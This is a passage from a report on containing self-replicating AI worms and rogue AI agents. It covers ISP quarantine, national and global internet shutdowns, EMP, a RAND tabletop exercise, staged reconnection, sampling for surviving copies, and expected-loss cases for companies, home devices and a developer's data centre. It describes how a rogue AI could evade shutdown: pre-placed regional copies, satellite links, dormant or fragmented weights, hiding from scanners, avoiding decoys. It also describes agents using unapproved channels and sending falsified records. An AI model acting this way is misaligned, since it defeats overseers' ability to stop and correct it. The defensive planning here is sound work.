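A content filter needs a consistent pattern in the traffic to match. Moore and colleagues noted that if a worm's code were different on every machine, a filter would need a new description for each one and would work no better than a list of addresses. An AI worm's attacks vary from target to target, and a login with a stolen password looks much like an employee's. Encryption also hides the content of most internet traffic from providers. Even if every copy sent the same weights file, the encrypted data would look different each time. Providers could still see which addresses were communicating, when, and how much data they sent.

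Narrower filters could still help. The worm in Zhou and Freeman's eight-machine test entered through a port that developers use to test Android devices. Households rarely need to accept internet connections on that port, so providers could block them, as they blocked Slammer, with little harm. But the worm might then try another way in, and the filter would not protect a television box from an infected device in the same home.

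Providers could go further and block direct connections between homes. People could still browse the web and stream films, which mostly come from companies' servers, but some games, file sharing and home cameras would stop working. A model split across boxes in different homes would lose its links unless the worm relayed the data through a server, which defenders could look for. Nobody has tested such a filter against an AI worm, but it is probably the closest modern equivalent to blocking port 1434.

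When a distant network blocks an infected address, it can also cut off uninfected customers, because internet providers often put many customers behind one shared address. The infected customer's own provider can tell these customers apart, so it is better placed to restrict the right connection.

### National shutdowns

Governments have often cut people off from the internet, mainly to control information. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to a 2026 report by the telecoms company Vodafone. That broke the record set in 2024, according to *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026). These cases are good evidence of what governments can do and of the harm shutdowns cause, but they don't show how well a shutdown would contain a worm.

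Egypt's government cut the country off from the internet shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests. Within about 20 minutes, internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes, the announcements that other networks use to reach them. One provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for a few more days. The government restored access on 2 February. The OECD estimated that the shutdown directly cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day.

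More recent shutdowns have lasted from days to months. The Taliban cut off almost all of Afghanistan for about two days from 29 September 2025, which disrupted banks and flights. Iran imposed a blackout on 8 January 2026, during protests, and eased it later that month. A second blackout, during the war with Israel and the United States, lasted from 28 February to 26 May, according to *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026). *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) puts its length at 88 days and describes access returning gradually.

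Iran's communications minister has said that the wartime restrictions caused direct losses and reduced revenue in the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية*. Such losses are hard to estimate reliably. Most estimates multiply a country's daily economic output by the share that depends on the internet and by the proportion of people cut off. Some add an allowance for effects on other businesses.

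The estimated cost of a shutdown depends heavily on how connected the country is assumed to be. In a 2016 report for Facebook, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a full shutdown costs $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people in a highly connected country, and $6.6 million in a moderately connected one. At those rates, Iran, with about 90 million people, would lose about $19 billion over 88 days if it were highly connected and about $5 billion if it were moderately connected. Neither figure is a measurement of what Iran lost.

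Such estimates can be too high or too low for other reasons. Some customers buy later what they couldn't buy during a shutdown. The cost per day can also rise over time, because a small online business may survive two days offline but not three months. The OECD's figure for Egypt counted only lost telecoms and internet revenue, not losses in tourism, online shopping or call centres. In Iran, the effects of the blackout are hard to separate from those of the war. None of these methods puts a price on a patient's delayed treatment or a family's inability to find out whether relatives are safe.

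### What gets through

Even a severe national shutdown can leave some users connected. Iranian internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level for much of the second blackout, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026). Yet Bitcoin activity fell to roughly 20% of its usual level near the start and then climbed past 75% by the end. EconoTimes cautions that this doesn't show whether ordinary households could reach their money. But some users clearly had a connection, and a Bitcoin payment needs very little data.

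Much of what the copies of an AI worm would send one another is small. A stolen password or a short instruction takes up less than a kilobyte, while a small model takes up several gigabytes. A shutdown that let through 1% of traffic would probably do more to stop copies from sending their weights abroad than to stop them from communicating.

Satellites are likely to make leaks harder to prevent. Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said in September 2026 that if the satellite service Starlink became widespread, the state would have to cut the country's electricity to stop people getting online in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab points out that the shutdown relied on equipment the state physically controls, which does not include satellite terminals. Cutting the electricity would switch off most infected machines, but it would also cut hospitals' normal power supply and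 soon shut down the phone network.

If a government cuts its country's international links, machines inside the country can still attack one another. To prevent this, it would also have to stop domestic traffic, as Iran reportedly did at the start of the January blackout. That would disable domestic banking and health systems that can otherwise keep working without foreign connections.

An emergency shutdown could also outlast the emergency. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Deliberately forgotten*, report that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common every year. A law that lets a government disconnect people because of a worm should therefore make each order expire after a few days unless a court or parliament renews it.

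### Shutting down the whole internet

Vermeer examined three ways the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice, mostly without other countries' agreement. The paper deliberately leaves out narrower steps such as cutting power to a data centre. The AI it assumes would be far more dangerous than the laboratory worms.

The first way is to repeat Egypt's shutdown worldwide. A small group of very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, connect the rest of the internet. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Egypt's government had authority over the providers it needed, but many Tier 1 providers are outside the United States, and there is no official list of them. Automatic systems might also detect the change and reverse it. Vermeer adds that a very capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.

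Attacking the security certificates that some networks use to check routes would need fewer organisations to cooperate, but few networks have adopted the system. In a 2022 survey of participants in a routing security project, only 15% had reviewed or tested an early version.

The second way is to disable the domain name system, which converts names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. This makes the plan more politically practical. But the operators have nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world, and other computers keep their own records of recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day.

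Disabling domain name lookups would disrupt people's use of the internet more than the worm's spread. Software can connect directly to a numerical address, and the copies in the experiment by Guan and colleagues already passed new copies a list of targets. Most people don't know any numerical addresses, so they would lose access to websites, including those that offer patches.

The third way is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a large majority of traffic. Satellites, private links and connections within countries would still work. A more complete disconnection would need thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement, and would probably still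 only slow traffic down.

All three ways would contain the AI but not remove it, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet. Vermeer's strongest objections apply to a country acting alone and without preparation. Countries that had agreed in advance could each disconnect their own networks, which is much easier than one country trying to disconnect everybody.

### Electromagnetic pulse

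Vermeer considers whether detonating a nuclear weapon in space could destroy the machines that a rogue AI runs on. The detonation produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a piece of metal one centimetre long. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

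One weapon would produce a pulse close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The atmosphere needs time to recover between detonations, so they would have to be spaced out.

It is also unclear how much equipment the pulse would destroy. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. The electricity grid is more vulnerable because long wires pick up more energy. An attack could therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact while cutting off the power and communications people need to fight it. The AI might later recover from backups.

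The greatest danger is that other nuclear powers would mistake the detonations for the start of a war and retaliate. Defenders would also need to know which data centres the AI is using to aim the weapons well, and if they knew that, they could cut the power to those data centres instead.

### RAND's exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might choose between such measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, who had to advise the president. Current or former senior US officials filled seven of the 50 places across the four runs, government staff filled ten, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33.

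In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

The players' biggest difficulty in the first half was deciding who to blame. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a strong response, but if an AI was acting by itself, they would need China's help to secure networks quickly. They couldn't easily prepare for both, but they identified some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

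In the second half, the players considered options ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which systems those were, how the government could switch them off, or what else would stop working. To decide which infrastructure to protect, they fell back on the government's broad categories, such as energy and health care. Players in one run pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks they would use to coordinate a response. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

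The exercise is mainly evidence of what officials would lack in a crisis. The players could have answered several of their questions from an agreed list showing which systems to disconnect, who can disconnect them, and which services would fail. Governments can draw up such a list without knowing who or what will attack. The exercise can't show how likely such an outbreak is, because its designers decided how far and how fast the agents spread. It also can't show whether any of the measures would have worked.

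### Whether a shutdown would buy enough time

Joshua Keating argues in Vox that a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would copy itself to every server it could reach before people could react. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. A capable AI would have good reason to prepare for this. It could put a working model in each region, give every copy its own list of targets, arrange satellite connections, and leave some copies inactive until service returned. If it did all this, a shutdown would separate the copies without disabling them.

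But separated copies have fewer machines to attack, so a shutdown can still slow the spread. Suppose a worm has infected 10,000 machines, that number doubles every three days, and a shutdown prevents 80% of new infections. The table shows the number of infected machines after two weeks, assuming the worm doesn't run short of targets.

| | Nobody cleans machines | Defenders clean 10% of infected machines a day |
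|---|---|---|
| Internet stays on | 254,000 | 63,000 |
| Shutdown prevents 80% of new infections | 19,000 | 4,700 |

The shutdown reduces the total by more than 90% in both columns, but the outbreak shrinks only if defenders also clean at least 4.6% of the infected machines a day. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm couldn't receive fixes, so a government planning a shutdown should first distribute clean installation files to local stores and arrange another way for technicians to communicate.

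Two weeks is almost three times as long as Egypt's shutdown, and the 80% is only an assumption. Cutting international links would do much less against a worm that spread mainly within countries. It would help most in a country that the worm had barely reached, because a few infected machines are much easier to find and clean than thousands. But a government would also find it hardest to persuade people to give up the internet at that stage.

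## Reconnecting machines and checking for surviving copies

A shutdown stops an AI worm from spreading, but any surviving copy can restart the outbreak once people reconnect their machines. Defenders can't prove they have removed every copy. If they check 10,000 random machines out of a million and find them all clean, about 300 others could still be infected. Defenders therefore need to reconnect machines in stages, beginning with the login systems, and watch closely enough to catch a new outbreak while it is small.

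### How one copy restarts an outbreak

Suppose defenders miss one infected machine among a million that the worm can still break into, and the number of infected machines initially doubles every three days. By the growth equation behind the removal deadlines, the worm would hold about half the million after 60 days and 90% about ten days later. Constant doubling would reach about a million in 60 days, but the spread slows as the worm runs short of clean machines. Defenders could easily overlook the early spread, since only about one machine in a thousand would be infected after 30 days.

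*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successful replica in Palisade Research's experiment could go on to attack a new target. In the worm built by Guan and colleagues, copies on weaker machines depend on other machines to run the model. If defenders removed every machine that could run it, the remaining copies could do nothing until they regained contact with one. Guan and colleagues therefore overstate the worm's resilience when they say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise it.

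A single surviving copy may also die out by chance. If defenders keep removing 10% of infected machines a day, the chance that one copy and all its descendants disappear is about 43% (the removal rate of 0.1 divided by the spread rate of 0.231). The chance that ten separate survivors all die out this way is about 1 in 4,000. Reducing ten survivors to one is therefore worth a lot of effort, even if nobody can confirm that none remain.

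### What to reconnect first

An organisation should restore its login system first, because every other machine relies on it to check who may log in. Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* explains why reinstalling the servers isn't enough. Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, keeps copies of one database on several servers, so if an intruder gives an account extra permissions on one server, the change spreads to all the others, including any that staff have just reinstalled. According to Microsoft, the organisation can fully trust the database again only if it has a record of every change the intruder made, or a backup it knows to be good.

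An organisation with neither can build a small new directory for its most important users and systems. Staff should create new accounts, install new servers, and copy across data but not whole machines. The old directory can trust the new one, but the new one must not trust the old, or an account the worm created could work in both. If an organisation restores a backup instead, Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* advises keeping the first server off the normal network during the restore, for example by unplugging its network cable.

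The team should next reconnect the tools that detect infections and distribute patches, since it needs them to watch everything else. It can then reconnect the rebuilt segments one at a time, starting with those that run essential services. Links to partners should come last.

How long to watch each segment depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose one copy survives in a segment of several hundred machines, the number of copies doubles every three days on average, and the monitoring has a 10% chance each day of noticing each infected machine. The team would have about a 73% chance of noticing the infection within a week and 97% within two weeks. Watching 20 segments for two weeks each, one after another, would take about nine months. The team could save most of that time by running all the rebuilt segments at once, isolated from one another, for the first two weeks, then joining them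 one at a time, a day or two apart.

Before reconnecting the first segment, the team should agree on a rule for cutting a segment off again, while nobody is under pressure to keep a service running. For example, the engineer on duty could disconnect a segment immediately after one confirmed infection, and the team would reconnect nothing else until it knew how the worm got in. If infections appear in two segments at about the same time, the team should suspect something the segments share, such as the login system or a backup, and separate all the segments while it checks.

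### Where copies survive

Even a worm that made no attempt to hide could survive in places that a clean-up missed.

| Place | How a copy could survive | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Staff made the backup after the break-in, so it includes the worm's files | Restore it to an isolated machine and look for model weights and unfamiliar programs that start automatically; where possible, restore documents but not programs |
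| Removable media | A USB stick stays in a drawer throughout the clean-up | Block USB storage on rebuilt machines, and scan sticks on a computer with no network connection |
| Forgotten devices | A laptop's owner was on leave, or an old server was missing from the inventory | Compare the inventory with the devices that network equipment has recorded; keep unknown or returning devices on a separate network until somebody has checked them |
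| Cloud accounts | The worm used a stolen key to rent a machine | List the machines and keys in every account and region, look for unexpected charges, and revoke any key that nobody can explain |
| A partner's network | The partner cleaned less thoroughly or never noticed the infection | Ask for evidence of the clean-up, allow only the connections both sides need, and monitor them |

A partner's network is the hardest to check, because an organisation usually has no right to inspect it. Ireland's national health network connected many organisations that made their own security decisions. PwC found that the network had no "code of connection", a minimum security standard for everyone who joined, and recommended introducing one and a way to check compliance. After an outbreak, such a code would also give the operator clear grounds to refuse to reconnect a hospital that hadn't finished cleaning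 its machines.

### What a random check can prove

Defenders who can't examine every machine can check a random sample. Suppose they check 10,000 machines out of a million and find no infections. Each infected machine had a 1% chance of being in the sample, so if 300 were infected, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. They can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 300 machines, or 3 in 10,000, are infected.

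More generally, if a sample of n machines contains no infections, the 95% upper bound on the infected share is about 3/n. Disease researchers use the same rule. If all 1,248 animal samples in *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* were negative, the upper bound would be 0.24%.

A clean sample is much weaker evidence that no machines are infected. If ten machines were infected, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 90% of the time. A defender who initially thought ten infected machines and zero were equally likely should raise the probability of zero only from 50% to about 53%.

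In a review of methods for showing that a population is free of an infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) discuss this problem for cattle diseases. Certainty would require a perfect test of every animal, so animal health authorities instead choose a low level of infection and test enough animals to be confident of detecting the disease if it is at least that common. For a worm, defenders could choose the level based on how quickly any undetected copies could rebuild the network.

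| Machines checked, all clean | Infected machines that could remain (95% bound) | Time for them to grow to half a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 days |
| 10,000 | 300 | 35 days |
| 100,000 | 28 | 45 days |
| 950,000 | 1 | 60 days |

Checking ten times as many machines delays the worst case by only about ten days. At some point, defenders would do better to work on detecting new infections quickly or blocking the routes of infection.

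### When the check misses infected machines

These figures hold only if the check recognises every infected machine it examines. If it recognises only half of them, the bound from checking 10,000 machines doubles to about 600, and if it recognises one in ten, the bound rises to about 3,000. Defenders can compensate with a larger sample. In the first case, they would need 20,000 clean results to bring the bound back to 300. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas that allow for missed infections. A country might use these formulas to regain its disease-free status after an outbreak.

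A check that wrongly flagged one clean machine in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms in a sample of 10,000, by the formula in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*. A legitimately installed model could cause a false alarm. The team would have to investigate each alarm before calling the sample clean.

Unlike infected cattle, an AI worm might learn to recognise a scanner and hide from it. If all the copies could do this, the check might miss every one, and a larger sample wouldn't help. Defenders should therefore examine some machines in a way the worm can't influence, such as reading the disk from another computer while the machine is off. Guan and colleagues counted an infection only when both their own probes and the event logs showed it, which is sensible for measuring a worm's success. When deciding whether to reconnect a machine,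 however, defenders should treat it as suspect if any one check finds a problem.

The sample also has to be random, but well-managed machines are the easiest to sample. If 50,000 of the million machines aren't on any list, the result doesn't apply to them.

Defenders may do better by checking the machines at highest risk, an approach that Meletis and colleagues recommend for animals. Suppose ten machines are infected, and five are among 20,000 that defenders consider high-risk. Checking 10,000 of those 20,000 at random would miss all five only 3% of the time. But if defenders are wrong about which machines are high-risk, they could miss every infected machine.

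### Sinkholes and decoys

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the messages infected machines try to send to their controller. Defenders can set one up by taking over the controller's domain name. They then count the internet addresses that contact it each day, as researchers did for years with Conficker. The count is approximate because machines can share an address or change it, so it is more useful for showing whether a clean-up is making progress than for finding the exact number of infected machines.

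This method fails if the copies don't need a controller. A copy that plans its own attacks and can use a model on another infected machine may never contact an address that defenders can take over. The sinkhole could then receive no connections while thousands of machines are infected. Even with an ordinary botnet, a sinkhole can't count machines that are switched off or disconnected.

Decoys can detect some copies that a sinkhole would miss. A decoy is a machine that nobody uses, so any attempt to log in to it is suspicious. If one in every 100 machines that the worm could infect were a decoy, the worm would infect a decoy after about 100 infections on average. Starting from one survivor, that would take about 20 days, which is 40 days before the worm had infected half the machines. A decoy could raise the alarm sooner, because it also records failed attacks. But an AI worm might learn to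 avoid decoys, and an inactive copy would not attack them.

### Would restarting every computer work?

*Environments for killing AIs*, a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even restarting and reinstalling every computer in the world might not remove a rogue AI. The AI could put encrypted copies of itself into file-sharing networks, where strangers would download them without knowing what they were. It could also hack computers and hide small programs on them to reassemble it later. Or it could pay an unsuspecting person to keep CDs and run them on a given date.

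The author also doubts that governments could carry out such a restart. Even with worldwide agreement, police enforcement and a power blackout, starting every computer from a clean disc would take days. Hospitals would have their own power, some people would think it was a conspiracy, and gamers would reload saved games from infected memory sticks.

The argument is a convincing reason not to expect certainty, but a weaker reason to think that a restart would be useless. A stored copy does no harm until a person or program runs it, and no laboratory worm has shown the foresight that the essay assumes. If a million machines were infected and a restart cleaned 99.9% of them, 1,000 would remain infected. The infection could spread back to half of the million machines in about 30 days if nothing else changed. But if people also used the restart to close enough of the ways in, defenders might remove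 the remaining copies faster than they spread.

The essay uses "killing" a rogue AI to mean only depriving it of the ability to be a threat. One reader objected that cutting off the AI's access wouldn't kill it, because it would find another way back online. Removing the threat would require keeping the AI away from enough of the computers that could give it serious processing power. The author estimated that these belonged to about a million local networks, such as those of offices and universities, and proposed monitoring each network centrally so that suspicious machines could be disconnected. The author considers trust the main obstacle, since whoever ran such a system would have great power over other people's computers.

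The 2013 estimate is out of date, but the priority still makes sense for an AI worm. Two million cheap television boxes would provide only about as much computing power as a handful of AI servers, so defenders could reopen most services before cleaning every box. They would have to stop the boxes from connecting to larger machines, because a copy on a box could break into one and get the computing power it lacked.

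## Choosing between the measures: three worked cases

Defenders should choose the measure with the lowest expected loss. For a company with a worm on its own network, that usually means cleaning machines while the outbreak is small, and cutting connections before the worm spreads faster than staff can clean, which can happen within a few days. When the infected machines are home devices spread across many countries, nobody can order them all shut down, so defenders have to combine several partial measures. A developer whose agents are out of control in its own data centre should pause them even on weak evidence, because a pause does little harm compared with an escape. Most published response schemes are unclear about what should trigger a shutdown or who may order one.

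### Comparing expected losses

The expected loss from a measure has three parts:

expected loss = (harm per infected machine per day × machine-days of infection) + (cost of the measure per day × days it lasts) + (chance that it fails × further loss if it fails)

Ten machines infected for one day count as ten machine-days, as does one machine infected for ten days. The total depends largely on the worm's doubling time and how fast defenders can clean machines. The share of infections that defenders detect affects the chance of failure, because a crew may appear to be succeeding while undetected machines spread the worm faster than the crew can remove it. The other most important facts are how much harm an infected machine and a shutdown each do per hour. Deaths and delayed treatment are hard to convert into money, so a hospital should compare them separately.

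*AI Kill Switches*, written by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for the Georgetown research centre CSET, advises officials to find the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident, learn who controls it, and decide how to verify that it worked. This is a good checklist, but a mild measure that works slowly can result in more harm overall than a drastic one that works quickly.

The dollar amounts, outbreak sizes and repair crew size below are invented unless the text gives a source. Anyone using the method should replace them with their own figures.

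### A company with 10,000 machines

Suppose a company has 10,000 vulnerable machines and a crew that can rebuild 300 a day. The worm's spread rate is 0.231 a day, so it initially doubles every three days, and cleaned machines can catch it again. If I machines are infected, the crew exactly keeps up when

0.231·I·(1 − I/10,000) = 300

The solutions are about 1,530 and 8,470. Below 1,530 infected machines, the crew cleans faster than the worm spreads and eventually finishes. Above 1,530, the outbreak grows even with the crew working at full speed. It levels off near 8,470, where so few clean machines are left that the worm infects only 300 a day. A crew twice as large would eventually clean every machine, however many were infected at the start, because this worm never infects more than about 578 machines a day.

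If 1,000 machines were infected and the crew started immediately, it would finish in about six days by cleaning alone. If the company waited a little over two days, the number of infected machines would pass 1,530, and the same crew could never finish unless the company also cut connections.

The company can move this tipping point by isolating segments that are still healthy. The worm then has fewer machines to attack, so the number still connected replaces the 10,000 in the equation.

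| Machines still connected, including infected ones | Tipping point | Level that larger outbreaks approach |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,530 | 8,470 |
| 7,500 | 1,670 | 5,830 |
| 6,000 | 1,900 | 4,100 |
| 5,000 | None; the crew always wins | None |

Isolation makes little difference to the tipping point at first, but removes it once fewer than about 5,200 machines are still connected. These figures assume that the worm spends no time attacking machines it can't reach. If it did, isolation would help more.

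A company whose segments are all infected can still isolate them from one another and clean them one at a time. If it had 20 segments of 500 machines each, the worm could reinfect at most 29 machines a day in the segment where the crew was working. Even if every machine had been infected, the crew would clear each segment in under two days and the whole company in about five weeks.

Suppose each infected machine does $100 of harm a day, isolating a healthy half of the network costs $300,000 a day, and cutting every connection costs $1 million a day. The table gives the time the crew would need and the total loss, excluding the crew's wages.

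| Infected at the start | Clean only | Isolate the healthy half and clean | Disconnect everything and clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 days, $0.35 million | 5 days, $1.9 million | 3 days, $3.5 million |
| 1,500 | 23 days, $2.6 million | 12 days, $4.6 million | 5 days, $5.4 million |
| 2,000 | Never finishes | 26 days, $11.3 million | 7 days, $7.3 million |

With 2,000 machines infected, isolating half the network would work, but so slowly that disconnecting everything for a week would be cheaper. With 1,500, cleaning alone looks cheapest, but it would fail if the company had missed just 35 infected machines. Isolation costs $2 million more and leaves a much larger margin for error.

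The table leaves out the chance of a wrong count. Suppose the company can't tell whether 1,000 or 1,700 machines are infected, and it is choosing between cleaning alone and disconnecting everything. If the number is 1,000, disconnecting wastes about $3.2 million. If it is 1,700 and the company starts by cleaning, the number will climb to 2,000 in about a week. Disconnecting then would bring the total loss to $8.6 million, compared with $6.2 million for disconnecting at once. Cleaning first therefore has the lower expected loss unless the chance that 1,700 machines are infected is above about 57%. Delaying the decision to disconnect is reasonable here because the company is cleaning and counting in the meantime.

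With these costs, the company should start by disconnecting its backups, isolating its large graphics processors and cleaning infected machines. It should isolate healthy segments if the estimated number of infected machines passes 1,000 or hasn't fallen after three days of cleaning. If the estimate passes about 1,650, it should disconnect everything, because isolating half the network is no longer cheaper. The estimate has to include undetected infections. If scans find only 60% of infected machines, 1,000 detected infections mean about 1,670 in total, which is enough to justify disconnecting everything.

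Cleaning was the wrong choice if rebuilt machines keep returning to the list, or if the crew finds close to 300 new infections a day. Disconnecting was probably unnecessary if technicians examine the disconnected machines and find few infections they didn't already know about.

### A million home devices in many countries

Now suppose a worm is running on a million television boxes and routers in 50 countries. The number of infected devices doubles every three days, and many more can still be infected. Each infected device causes 50 cents of harm a day, so the total starts at $500,000 a day.

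In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) describes a similar case, a "swarm" of self-replicating agents spread across cloud services and consumer devices. The agents are individually unsophisticated but collectively hard to eradicate. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down data centres and networks works only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, and an AI on consumer devices may not depend on it.

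A takedown is worth trying first because it is quick and works in every country at once. It can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If it cost $1 million and had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the worm, the expected reduction in harm would exceed the cost in about a week. But defenders shouldn't wait for the result before asking internet providers to act.

Provider quarantine should be the main measure. It was effective in the Mirai trial, but the provider's reports on a typical day listed only about a tenth of its infected customers. If each day's report covered a new random tenth and every provider acted on it immediately, quarantine would remove about 10% of infected devices a day. At that rate, providers would also have to cut the spread by 57%, perhaps by blocking direct connections between homes.

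Providers in some countries would probably refuse or never reply. Suppose those that took part served 60% of vulnerable homes and could quarantine every infected device immediately. If the worm chose its targets at random, 60% of its attacks would achieve nothing, but it would still double every 7.5 days in the other homes. With 80% of homes covered, it would double every 15 days. To make the outbreak shrink, somebody would have to remove more than 9.2% of the remaining infected devices a day at 60% coverage, or more than 4.6% at 80%. If the worm learned to avoid the networks that took part, these rates would be too low.

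Remote cleaning could fill part of this gap in countries where the government allows it but providers won't act. It takes the longest of the three measures to prepare, so defenders should start preparing it on the first day, even if they may never use it.

| Measure | When to start | When to go further | Signs that it was the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | As soon as defenders identify a server or account the copies share | New infections continue at the same rate a day later | The copies switch to another server, or start destroying data when they lose contact |
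| Provider quarantine | The same day, in every country where providers agree | New infections per day haven't fallen after a week | Homes return to the list after release, or many quarantined homes turn out to be clean |
| Blocking direct connections between homes | Quarantine alone isn't reducing new infections | New infections still haven't fallen a week later | The copies relay their traffic through servers, while games and home cameras stop working |
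| Remote cleaning | Providers won't act, and a trial on a small group of devices has succeeded | Many devices can't receive the command or become infected again | Devices stop working after the command |

Defenders also have to decide when to lift the quarantine. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides its weights in pieces on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the model when it finds reports that people are relaxing their defences. No laboratory worm has done anything like this. Gruetzemacher's most reliable answer is to leave the equipment disconnected or replace it, but Gruetzemacher considers this unlikely to happen unless the damage had approached an existential scale.

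For cheap home devices, replacement is more realistic. Zhou and Freeman's television boxes cost $55 each, so replacing a million would cost $55 million. If quarantine first cleaned 92% of them, as it did in the Mirai trial, replacing the other 80,000 would cost $4.4 million. Owners who had ignored every warning might also accept a free box. The new model would have to come without a backdoor.

### Agents out of control in a developer's data centre

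In the third case, a developer's monitoring system raises an alert that several hundred test agents are exchanging messages through an unapproved channel. The developer owns every machine the agents run on and could stop them all within minutes, but the alert may be false.

Suppose pausing the tests costs $200,000 an hour in lost work. If the alert is real, the agents have a 2% chance of escaping in the next hour, and an escape would cost $500 million, so leaving them running for that hour has an expected cost of $10 million. Pausing costs 2% of that amount, so the developer should pause the tests if the chance that the alert is real is above 2%. That condition is met even if 97 alerts in 100 are false.

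If the only switch also stopped a customer service worth $5 million an hour, the chance would have to be above 52% to justify using it. A developer that can pause its tests separately can act on much weaker evidence. Frequent false alarms are still expensive, since one hour-long pause every day would cost $73 million a year. OpenAI's rule to pause by default after 30 minutes fits this reasoning for internal tests.

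Lost work is a fairly weak reason to delay if the developer regularly saves the state of its runs. Losing evidence, as OpenAI did when it erased its agents' message board, is a more serious problem. The developer should therefore cut the agents' outside connections and revoke their credentials, then suspend the machines with their memory saved so that staff can copy the records afterwards. If the agents are already attacking somebody else's systems, stopping them matters more than preserving every record.

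The developer should next stop every copy of the model, including those serving customers, if the messages continue after the pause, if customer-facing copies show the same behaviour, or if an agent has gained access to the model's weights. It should shut down the whole data centre if staff can no longer trust the software they use to control the machines. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised shutdown mechanism disconnect the system by default instead of leaving it running.

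*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that developers never build a system that prevents its own emergency shutdown. If they discover an obstacle to shutdown, they should remove it before the AI continues any work that affects safety. If agents have caused harm by acting faster than their overseers could respond, the developer should review everything they did in that time, repair the harm and change the design before restarting. This is stricter than OpenAI's first response in July, when tests resumed after two days.

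The pause came too late if outside organisations report attacks, or if copies turn up on machines the developer doesn't own. Defenders then face one of the first two cases. The pause was unnecessary if the records show that the agents were using a channel their instructions allowed. The developer should then correct the monitoring rule but shouldn't punish the person who ordered the pause, because others may then hesitate to order one when it is needed.

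All this assumes that the developer controls the machines, but often it does not. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it in rented space. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, which sends the firm falsified records while it breaks into a few hundred organisations. The company that runs the building may be the first party able to stop the agent, but it might refuse to act without a court order.

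Colgan and colleagues conclude that American officials could not legally and quickly cut the power to such a system. Even if they could, the system might keep running, because backup power sustained data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent incidents. Contracts for licensed models and rented data-centre space should therefore state who may order an immediate shutdown, and on what evidence.

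### Where published response schemes are vague

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how severe the response should be. Class 0 covers measures up to shutting down one data centre, which fits the developer's case. Class 1 covers serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as disrupting networks or closing cloud regions. Class 2 covers emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure, which Gruetzemacher would reserve for an imminent loss of human control over society because they could affect billions of people.

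These classes are useful for planning, because officials who use them have to consider collateral damage before an emergency. They are less useful as triggers, because officials must judge which restrictions an incident warrants before they can tell which class it belongs to, and Gruetzemacher calls the lines between the classes "grey". The paper also leaves detection and verification out of its scope, although they would supply the evidence for a trigger. It says that higher classes need approval from higher levels of government but doesn't name the offices.

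Gruetzemacher also recommends using automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt stock trading, for accidents, and having officials approve each step against an AI that is deliberately resisting control. But defenders, like the players in the exercise by Smith and colleagues, may not know the cause in the first hours. The growth calculations don't depend on the cause, so defenders can use the same early triggers for a criminal's worm and an escaped AI.

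The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill introduced in July 2026, is much more specific about authority. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a company to stop a model. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A company that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

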